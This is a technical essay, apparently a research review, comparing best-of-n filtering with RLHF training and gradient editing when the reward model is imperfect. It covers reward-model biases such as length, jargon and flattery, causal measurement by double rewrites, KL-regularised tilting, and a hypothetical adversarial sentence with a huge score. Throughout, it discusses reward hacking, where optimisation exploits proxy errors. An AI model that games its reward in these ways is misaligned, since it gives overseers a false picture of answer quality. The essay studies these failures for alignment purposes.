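Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, objected that the result follows from a limit built into the model. He argued that the model cannot become both more truthful and more persuasive because the weights must sum to 1, and that filtering does better only because it draws many samples and picks the best. He thought that in training with a penalty on KL divergence from the base model, only such a limit could produce this kind of mismatch. Without the penalty, he thought the comparison would depend on the details of gradient descent, though training and filtering seemed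 quite similar to him in practice.

Marks replied that the example contains three different limits:

- The architecture can produce only weighted sums of three normal variables. Even with unrestricted weights, it could never reproduce the distribution that filtering gives, or the one that is optimal under a KL penalty.
- The submodules are only so good at producing true or persuasive text.
- The submodules compete for a fixed amount of control over the output.

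He took Christiano's objection to be about the architecture. This limit didn't worry him much, because he saw no reason to expect a real network to approximate such an odd distribution well either. He was most nervous about the assumption of competition, which reflects an intuition that a model cannot imitate an honest economist and a deceptive agent in the same text, so whichever scores better takes over. But he did not know how far real capabilities trade off against each other. Christiano shared that worry, since the assumption seemed to directly imply that fine-tuning always trades truth for persuasion.

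If we drop the fixed budget and let each weight vary independently from 0 to 1, training raises both α and γ to 1 and leaves β unchanged, because β doesn't affect persuasiveness. The trained model then averages 3 on persuasiveness and 1.33 on truth, twice the truth of the original model's unfiltered outputs. Filtering the original model to a persuasiveness of 3 would still give more truth, 1.67, but would take about 90,000 samples per output. So the fixed budget explains why truth fell to zero, but not all of filtering's advantage.

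Marks doubted that the example described the failures people observe in RLHF, because best-of-n never fails in his model but does in experiments. He thought it useful mainly for showing that training amplifies the capabilities that cause high scores, while filtering depends only on which capabilities correlate with high scores.

### Which features cause a high score

To apply any of this to a real reward model, one needs to know which features of a text cause high scores and which merely accompany them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure this by rewriting answers. The obvious way to test whether a reward model favours long answers is to compare the average reward R of long and short ones:

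E[R | long] − E[R | short].

But long answers may also be more careful or better formatted, and this comparison includes the effects of those features. The causal effect of length is the average change in reward when the same answer becomes longer and nothing else about it changes.

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change one attribute, but GPT-4o also makes unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. They therefore had it rewrite the new answer to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewrites with each other. Neither rewrite contains the typos, so correcting them doesn't affect the comparison.

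They tested the method on film reviews with a known answer. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Typos lower the reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed an ever larger penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

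For several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measure it. A reward model designed to correct this bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

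Comparing filtering with intervention requires both the correlation between length and reward and the causal effect of length on reward. The correlation predicts how filtering will change length, and the causal effect predicts how much score a model can gain by padding. Suppose long answers score well mostly because careful answers tend to be long. Filtering will then return longer answers, which will usually be more careful, while padding an answer will barely raise its score. A large correlation with a small causal effect is therefore favorable for both methods.

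The method's proof holds only if GPT-4o's unrequested changes are the same on average in both directions and their effect on the reward does not depend on the attribute. Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative sentiment, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". *BiasReducer* (2026) instead handles unrequested changes by subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite when it measures verbosity or emoji use.

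Recent work still sometimes uses correlations as evidence of causal effects. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its reward model gives nearly the same average reward to mathematical answers of every length, while standard reward models strongly favour short ones. But the answers compared at each length are different, and the short ones may simply be better.

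### Features that people do not value

A feature that causes high scores is a problem only if it does not also make the answer better. *RATE* measures only the reward, so it cannot separate useful features from useless ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used *RATE*'s double rewrites to make answers longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and asked people which version they preferred. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgement with the choices of four reward models.

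Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. A feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure, where the reward models chose the version with lists or similar formatting 89.5% of the time. In the three-route example, adding structure is like raising Z, and adding jargon or vagueness is like raising E.

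The reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had preferred that one 54.4% of the time. When jargon was isolated by rewriting, its correlation with human preference was lower. People may have preferred the original answers for other qualities that accompany technical language. If so, filtering those answers for jargon would also have tended to select for these qualities, but training a model to add jargon would not produce them. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable to the judges. The experiment had only 100 pairs per feature, too few to determine which explanation is right.

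A model can exploit a feature only if it controls that feature. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a reward model to score the same response under prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. The response's reward is higher when the prompt mentions a white person instead of a black person, by 0.331 if the model wrote the response for the white prompt and by 0.153 if it wrote it for the black prompt. The part of this increase common to both cases has no effect on best-of-n or on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, because it adds the same amount to all of them. But the difference between the two figures shows that the reward model also gives higher scores to responses tailored to the demographic attribute, and the model can learn to write those.

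### Closing one route at a time

A developer who knows that a reward model favours some useless feature will naturally try to correct the model. Several methods do this by training it on rewritten answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon, vagueness or another feature to answers that people had rejected, and trained reward models to keep preferring the answers people had chosen. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also rewrites answers to be better or worse in one relevant respect, and adds pairs labelled as ties to teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences.

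Correcting one feature can cause training to increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token (unit of text) it produced. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to unhedged answers because they sound confident.

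Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed it either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. They prove this by constructing four base models for which the reward model, the correction and all the test results are identical, but training helps some and harms others. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked.

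They recommend running best-of-n or a short period of training with the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Best-of-n can reveal some failures because, like training, it depends on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to many prompts, one published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models they tested now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias in either direction. A filter using those corrected scores would still return answers that are too short, even though it would leave the base model unchanged.

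## How training and editing reach outputs the base model almost never produces

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was in the base model. Training and direct editing have no such limit. Even so, training a language model almost never makes it literally leave the support of the base distribution (the set of outputs with non-zero probability), though people sometimes describe the difference that way.

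### Zero probability and very small probability

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token i in its vocabulary it computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, and it chooses token i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. The support therefore contains every sequence of tokens up to the length limit, including gibberish, and training cannot make the model produce a text outside it.

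Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments under Buck Shlegeris's post and named two exceptions. One is rounding, which can turn a very small probability into exactly zero. The other is top-p sampling, a common setting that at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of p. Under top-p sampling, a text has zero probability if any of its tokens is discarded.

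However, many ordinary texts fall outside this narrower support, so whether a text has exactly zero probability is a poor guide to how strange it is. Suppose the setting discards tokens with a combined probability of 2% at each step. A 200-token text sampled without the setting then has a 98.2% chance of containing at least one token that the setting would have discarded.

The base probability of a single text is also a poor guide, because even ordinary texts have tiny probabilities. If each token has a probability of about 37%, or 1 nat of surprise, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The density ratio is more useful, and so is the total base probability of all texts that share some property, such as citing an invented study. The n samples given to a filter are likely to include a text with that property only if n is at least comparable to one divided by this total.

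### The thirty-nat comparison

Chan wrote that reinforcement learning regularly finds text 30 or more nats away from the base distribution. To move that far, best-of-n would need about e³⁰, or 10¹³, samples for each answer, which is too many to be practical. He made the remark informally and gave no data. He called the quantity cross-entropy, but the comparison with best-of-n only works if the 30 nats are a log density ratio, because an ordinary 200-token answer already has a cross-entropy far above 30 nats.

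A divergence of 30 nats is a small change when spread over a long answer. In a 200-token answer it comes to 0.15 nats per token, so each token is on average 16% more likely under the trained model than under the base model. These ratios multiply, so small preferences about wording can make the whole answer ten trillion times more likely. A large divergence therefore does not by itself mean that the text has become bizarre.

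Training can move this far without drawing ten trillion samples because it works in stages. Suppose a reward model gives extra credit for each of four unrelated features, and each feature appears in one base answer in 1,000. All four appear together in one answer in 10¹², so a filter would need about a trillion samples to find one. Training only has to find the features separately. A few thousand samples will include several answers with each feature, and the updates make those answers more likely. As all four features become common, answers that combine them become common too.

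This works only because the reward model gives partial credit. If it rewarded only outputs with all four features, training would have nothing to reinforce until it happened to sample one, and its odds of doing so would start out the same as a filter's.

Chan argued that the implausibility of what reinforcement learning finds is not enough to conclude that filtering is safer, because best-of-10¹³ is not clearly safe either. In the example above, a filter that strong would find about ten answers with all four features, and would return one of them if nothing else scored higher. Filters used in practice avoid such answers largely because those filters are weak.

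Erik Jenner replied with his two-variable example, which compares the two methods at equal strength, and Chan saw no disagreement between them.

### A learned score outside the range of its data

A reward model is a function fitted to examples, and the fit constrains its errors only on texts similar to those examples. Many different functions fit the same examples almost equally well but score other texts differently. On texts unlike the examples, the reward model may therefore score some too high and others too low. An optimiser that changes an output to raise its score will tend to produce texts that are scored too high, because a positive error raises the score just as real value does.

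A small calculation shows how badly this can go even with a proxy that tests well on ordinary outputs. Suppose 1,001 numbers describe each output, and in the base distribution they are independent and normal with mean 0. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and the others have 0.1. The goal V is the first number. The fitted score U correctly gives that number a weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the other 1,000, which don't affect V. The variance of U in the base distribution is then 1 + 1,000 × 0.1² × 0.1² = 1.1, and its correlation with V is 0.95.

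Under filtering, each number's contribution to the rise in U is proportional to its squared weight times its variance. The useless numbers hardly vary, so 91% of the rise comes from V. On average, the best of 1,000 samples has a U of 3.4 and a V of 3.1.

An average output can also be edited by following the gradient of U, the direction in which U rises fastest. Each number then contributes to the rise in proportion to its squared weight, however little it normally varies, so only 1/11, or 9%, of the rise comes from V. An edit that raises U by 3.4 raises V by 0.31. An edit that raises U by 11 raises V by 1 and each of the other numbers by 0.1, which is one standard deviation. No single number would look unusual after this larger edit, but shifting every output this way would give a KL divergence of about 500 nats from the base distribution, because the thousand small shifts add up.

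V still rises in this example, but slowly. In many real problems, V falls once an output leaves its normal range, as when a change to a protein stops it from folding. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this kind of extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They warn that weak optimisation may give no sign of the breakdown that stronger optimisation will cause.

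In principle, a Bayesian estimate that allowed for such errors would solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is reliable, because the optimiser would then be searching for proposals that score well on that estimate.

### Designing proteins from a fixed set of measurements

Biologists and engineers often have measurements for a set of designs but can't measure more. In offline design, a researcher fits a model to these measurements and uses it to propose better designs. The model's prediction is the proxy U, and the real property is the goal V. These problems provide the clearest experiments on editing, because a researcher can set up a test that allows the true value of every proposal to be checked afterwards.

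An early example compared optimising a prediction with conditioning on it. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, start with a generative model p(x) fitted to known sequences. They aim to sample from

p(x | S) = P(S | x) p(x) / P(S),

where S is the event that the property is high according to the predictive model. This is the distribution that one would get by sampling from p(x) and keeping the sequences that pass. Simple filtering would take too long because S is so rare, so their method, CbAS, approaches it in stages:

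1. Draw sequences from the current generative model, q(x), and score them.
2. Set a threshold near the top of the predicted values.
3. Weight each sequence by its chance of passing the threshold, multiplied by p(x)/q(x).
4. Refit the generative model to the weighted sequences, and repeat.

CbAS is an intervention because it changes the generative model's parameters, but its target is still a filtered version of the original distribution. This is because it weights sequences using the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the original model and q is the current one. A sequence gets a small weight if the current model produces it often but the original model rarely did. DbAS is similar but lacks this ratio, so the two methods provide a nearly controlled comparison.

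The test was to design a brightly fluorescent protein. Brookes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to real fluorescence measurements and treated its output as the truth. They then trained the predictive models on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest 20%, so finding a bright protein meant going well beyond the training data. They compared CbAS with seven other methods, limiting each method to 10,000 sequences or gradient steps per run, and repeated the test with three kinds of predictive model.

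DbAS and two other methods that did not use p(x) produced sequences with high predicted fluorescence but low true fluorescence. CbAS achieved the highest true fluorescence, and the sequences it predicted to be brighter were brighter. The experiment shows how a learned score can mislead an optimiser, but the true fluorescence values were simulated and no laboratory confirmed the designs.

Later results were more mixed. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared several methods on seven tasks. One of them was plain gradient ascent, which repeatedly edits a design x by the rule

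xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η∇f(xₖ),

where f is the fitted model and η is the step size. The table gives true scores, and higher is better.

| Design task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CbAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.865 |
| DNA that binds a given protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.927 |
| DNA sequence for high ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.694 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.503 |
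| Body of an "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.876 |
| Body of a "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| Controller for a "Hopper" robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.141 |

Gradient ascent failed as expected on the Ant robot task, producing a design about half as good as the best one already in the data. CbAS improved on that best design. But on the biological tasks, gradient ascent did as well as CbAS or better.

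The scoring may be part of the reason. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table reports the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials, so a method that produced 127 useless proteins and one good one would do well. The DNA-binding task also leaves little room to stray, because there are only 65,536 possible sequences of eight bases.

CbAS was the method that failed on the Hopper task, where each design is the 5,126 weights of a neural network and the data contain only 3,200 examples. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of modelling the valid designs. Conditioning on a distribution works only as well as the model of that distribution. Filtering a language model avoids this problem because the developer samples directly from the base distribution instead of estimating it.

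Trabucco and colleagues addressed this by correcting the proxy. While fitting it, they ran 50 steps of gradient ascent from the training designs and lowered its predictions for the designs they reached. They also raised its predictions for the training designs, to keep it from becoming too pessimistic everywhere. Gradient ascent on the corrected proxy averaged a normalised score of 0.985 across the seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for ordinary gradient ascent and 0.699 for CbAS. It also beat the best design in the data on every task. An intervention can therefore do better than conditioning if the proxy has been corrected for the designs the intervention will reach.

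*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved, noting that direct optimisation often yields biologically invalid sequences that exploit the model's errors. A common response is to avoid designs about which an ensemble of models is uncertain. The paper argues that uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish unfamiliar sequences that could work from those that are biologically impossible. Its method therefore combines the ensemble's predictions with a foundation model trained on large collections of unlabelled sequences. The foundation model also proposes the mutations.

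### Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually samples answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, rather than following the gradient of the score with respect to the text. It can only reinforce answers that some version of the model has already written. It is therefore an open question how far training takes a language model beyond what one could find by sampling the base model many times.

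Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. Researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is the success rate of a filter that always picks a correct answer when the k samples include one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained to give correct final answers. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from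 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

A base model might guess some of these answers correctly. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of grade-school math questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Programming tasks, where guessing correctly is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

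Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found a smaller effect of the same kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on competitive programming problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, and pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They suggest that some correct programs that were unlikely under the base model became almost unreachable after training.

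Yue and colleagues also claim that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base model. If this means only that the base model could produce them, it is trivial, since the base model gives every text a positive probability. They acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they rely on the base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 samples. They offer little direct evidence about individual texts. They sampled 16 answers to each of two competition problems from the trained model and found that the base model gave these answers a relatively high probability per token.

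These results are compatible with Chan's 30 nats because the two figures measure different things. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 50%, correct answers as a group become 50 times as likely, a log ratio of 3.9 nats. The KL divergence between whole texts can be far greater, because it also includes changes in wording, layout and length. Grouping texts into categories, such as correct and incorrect, can never increase the divergence. A model may therefore be 30 nats from its base and still solve only problems that the base model solves at least once in a few hundred attempts.

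For the same reason, pass@k can miss rare abilities. A limit of 256 samples corresponds to 5.5 nats. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 77% chance that 256 samples will contain no solution. A problem that looks unsolvable in such a test may therefore be one the model solves only rarely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training tends to stay within the base model's range. In GRPO, the update depends on how far each answer's reward rᵢ differs from the average for its group:

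Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong and earns 0, every Aᵢ is 0, and the rewards from that problem contribute nothing to the update. The problems beyond the model's current ability are the ones from which it learns nothing.

Their solution is to start training with outside help. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limits of the model's ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, before applying ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts,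 the new method solved 226. However, it failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

Because a teacher was involved, this is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do on its own. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends the range of problems a model can solve. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, itself trained on the solutions of a strong reasoning model, solved none of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at the first attempt. Limits on answer length or formatting errors may have made models appear unable to solve some problems.

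The results for reinforcement learning without the teacher averaged −0.5 points but varied widely between models. With one base model, Qwen3-8B, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, higher than with the teacher. With a Llama model of similar size, pass@256 on a broader set of 500 problems fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. Whether training widens or narrows a model's range seems to depend on the model and the problems, so neither result justifies a general rule. Cai and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025) for the claim that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually do so.

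All these experiments reward correct answers or passed tests, so they may understate how far training can go with a learned reward model. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so answers in a group rarely tie and training nearly always has a difference to reinforce. When Bagirov and colleagues replaced the fraction of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward, which produces more ties, pass@1 fell to 9.2%, less than half its level before training. The fraction of tests passed gives credit for partial progress towards a correct program, and a reward model can likewise give credit for partial progress towards an answer that exploits its errors.

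## When training gives the same result as filtering

Developers usually train a language model on the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. With the usual form of this penalty, the best possible trained model is a reweighted version of the base model, and the relationship between score and goal is exactly the same in its outputs as in filtered outputs.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

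Let π be the base distribution and p the distribution of the trained model's outputs. KL-regularised training chooses p to maximise

J(p) = E_p[U] − β·KL(p‖π).

Here E_p[U] is the trained model's average score, KL(p‖π) is its divergence from the base model, and β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of what the optimum is. Define

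p*(y) = π(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the base distribution, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(y) = β·log(p*(y)/π(y)) + β·log Z. If we substitute this for U in the objective, the terms containing π cancel, leaving

J(p) = β·log Z − β·KL(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the unique optimum is p = p*. This distribution is called the exponential tilt of π.

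*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for p* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as the prior, exp(U/β) as the likelihood, and p* as the posterior. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as almost certain.

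One can also reach p* without training, by drawing answers from the base model and keeping each with probability exp((U − M)/β), where M is the highest possible score, until one is kept. An answer that scores β below the maximum is kept 37% of the time, and one that scores 3β below is kept 5% of the time. A threshold filter is the special case where U is 0 for answers that pass and minus infinity for answers that fail. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat filtering and KL-regularised training as two ways of approximating a posterior, one by drawing samples and the other by adjusting a model's weights.

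The ratio p*(y)/π(y) depends on the answer only through its score. Answers with the same score therefore keep their relative frequencies, so the distribution of V at each score is the same as in the base model. In the earlier example, three groups of answers are correct 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, training with β = 1 changes their shares from 30%, 60% and 10% to 11%, 61% and 28%, which raises overall accuracy from 44% to 55%. With β = 0.5, accuracy reaches 65%. It cannot exceed 80%, which is also the limit for best-of-n.

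For normal variables, if U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the tilt moves its mean to 1/β, leaves its standard deviation at 1, and has a divergence of 1/(2β²) nats. An average score of 3.24 requires a β of about 0.31. With a correlation of 0.6, V then averages 1.94, the same as under best-of-1000.

In the three-route example, reaching that score by raising only the confident tone (E) takes 13.1 nats and leaves V at 0. The tilt takes 5.2 nats and, like filtering, raises accuracy (Z) by 1.94 and tone by 1.30. The penalty rules out the worthless route, but it also rules out the best one, raising only Z, which would take 8.7 nats.

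The difference is larger in the example where 1,000 useless numbers each had a small weight in the score. Editing along the gradient took about 500 nats to raise U by 11 and V by 1. The tilt would take 55 nats to raise U by 11 and V by 10.

### What Shlegeris concluded

Buck Shlegeris used this result to answer David Dalrymple's claim that reinforcement learning breaks the correlation between what raters reward and what they want. The trained model's output distribution is the base distribution weighted towards answers the overseer likes. As far as Shlegeris could tell, this doesn't generally lead to more causal failure than best-of-n. He was not fully satisfied with the argument, because the KL penalty seemed unprincipled to him and he would have preferred not to rely on it.

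He later made clear that he was not claiming that the two methods give the same outputs. His claim was that nobody can say which does worse at a given score level without further assumptions about the joint distribution of score and true value. The normal example shows why. Best-of-1000 and a tilted model with the same average score of 3.24 spread their scores differently:

| Score | Share of best-of-1000 outputs | Share of tilted model's outputs |
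|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | almost none | 11% |
| 3 to 3.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Above 4.5 | 0.3% | 10% |

If V averages 0.6 times U at every value of U, the spread doesn't matter. The tilted model does worse if answers scoring above 4.5 mostly exploit errors in the reward model, and the filter does worse if some flaw spoils answers scoring between 3 and 3.5.

Shlegeris concluded that there was no particular reason to think reinforcement learning is worse. This is slightly overstated, because the two kinds of flaw are not equally likely. Reward models have seen few examples of extremely high-scoring text, so their errors are probably worst at the highest scores, where the tilted model produces more of its outputs. But this argument concerns extremal failure, while Dalrymple's objection was about causal failure, which does not occur at the optimum.

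### What the equivalence requires

Dalrymple replied that he felt slightly better about RLHF, but not much. He had thought its only KL penalty was the one inside PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. PPO limits only how far each update moves the model from its previous version, so many small updates can still move it far from where it started. InstructGPT's training also penalised the total distance from the base model, and the proof needs that second penalty.

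The proof also describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. If a model's J falls short of the best possible J by g, its divergence from p* is g/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any property of its outputs then differs from the frequency under p* by at most √(g/(2β)). This bound is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it allows any difference. Developers cannot easily check how close a model is to the optimum, because the best possible J depends on Z, an average over every text the base model could write.

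Dalrymple doubted that training would come close to matching a filter. He accepted that a model is equivalent to a filter if it always passes some threshold and otherwise stays as close as possible to the base model. But he expected gradient descent to concentrate on a few passing answers before the penalty took effect. Once an answer becomes very rare, training seldom samples it, so it has few chances to restore it.

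Lawrence Chan replied that the developer should then increase the penalty. This helps, but it also changes the optimum. Suppose passing answers score 1, failing answers score 0, and one in 100 of the base model's answers passes. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), so β can be at most about 0.11 for 99% of the trained model's answers to pass.

Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty (β = 0), the optimal model collapses, putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. If several texts tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. A model that repeats one worthless answer with a passing score then does as well on the objective as one that gives every passing answer in its original proportion. With any positive β, only the original proportions are optimal. Causal failure can therefore occur at β = 0 even if the optimiser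 is perfect.

Dalrymple also argued that the weight of the penalty involves a trade-off. At a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ the penalty would not prevent causal failure, and at 10¹⁰ the model would hardly respond to feedback. Chan answered that conditioning on a high enough proxy score has the same problem. Chan is right at the exact optimum, where β only sets how strongly one selects, as n does in best-of-n. But Dalrymple's concern matters in practice, because the same optimisation error leaves the model further from p* when β is small. If training comes within 0.01 of the best possible J, the divergence from p* is 0.02 nats when β is 0.5 but 10 nats when β is 0.001.

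A single β also selects harder on some prompts than on others. With β = 0.5, if the scores of a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 1, the mean score rises by 2 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the original model is 2 nats. If the standard deviation is 2, the mean rises by 4 standard deviations and the divergence is 8 nats. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores within each prompt, so it selects equally hard on both.

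Even at convergence, training can reach only the distributions the network can represent, and Korbak and colleagues note that p* may not be one of them. If training could change only the tone, E, in the three-route example, then with β at 0.31 it would raise E by 1.30 and stop. U would also rise by 1.30, but V would not rise. Sam Marks's model with three submodules fails for a similar reason, as he and Paul Christiano recognised. The penalty prevents causal failure only if training can adjust the useful features of an answer as readily as the useless ones.

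Generalisation raises a similar difficulty, because a filter scores every answer it returns, while a trained model answers new prompts without anyone scoring the results. Those answers depend on what the model learned from a limited number of scored samples. If careful reasoning and a confident tone both earned reward during training, the tone might transfer to new subjects more easily than the reasoning. The model could then match p* on every training prompt and still have a lower V at a given score on new ones.

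In his reply, Dalrymple raised a different objection, that the method requires turning the reward into a probability distribution, which seemed computationally difficult. Chan called this a misunderstanding. The derivation supports Chan, because β·log Z is a constant that training doesn't require computing.

The developer also has to estimate the divergence from samples. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, warn that an optimiser can exploit errors in this estimate. They found that the estimated divergence did not reflect large differences in answer length. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model reaches a set divergence. Early stopping limits how far the model moves but not the direction, so the proof does not cover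 it.

During RLHF, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, but this pattern doesn't show that training follows the tilt or that the useful features improved. Yuntao Bai and colleagues found the pattern, and Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain it. If scores were normal, a series of tilts with ever smaller β would produce it, because the average score would be √(2·KL). But shifting only the tone would also raise the average score in proportion to √KL, with a lower slope.

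### One sentence with a huge score

Chan agreed with Shlegeris, provided that the proxy has no very large upward errors. His counterexample has a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. A filter that keeps scores above 99 accepts about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one. If the base model is equally likely to write any of the sentences, the filter returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 outputs.

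Under the tilt, the outlier has a weight of exp(100,000/β). When β is large, the million ordinary sentences have a combined weight of about 10⁶·exp(50/β). The two are equal when

99,950/β = log 10⁶ ≈ 13.8,

which gives a β of about 7,200. Below that value, most of the trained model's outputs are the outlier. At that value, the outlier still makes up half of them, and the penalty is so strong that an ordinary sentence scoring 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one scoring 0. The average score of the ordinary sentences rises from 50 to 50.1. Making the outlier as rare as it is under the filter would take a β of about 21,700, which leaves the ordinary sentences almost exactly as they were.

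Chan thought it would be very tricky, if not impossible, to set the penalty correctly in such a case, and the arithmetic shows that no setting works. The earlier result about V still holds, because the outlier is just as bad under either method, but the methods differ in how often they return it. Best-of-n multiplies average harm by at most n. Training has no such guarantee, because the tilt puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an output can become.

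A real training run might never find the outlier. If it samples 100,000 sentences, it has only about a 10% chance of drawing the outlier at its original probability. That chance could rise during training if similar sentences earn partial credit and move the model towards the outlier. If the run never finds the outlier, its failure to reach the optimum protects the developer.

Chan noted that clipping the scores would remove the problem. If every score above 100 counts as 100 and β is 0.5, ordinary sentences average 99.5 and the outlier appears about once in 5,000 outputs. Clipping requires knowing the highest legitimate score, which is obvious in the example but less so for a real reward model.

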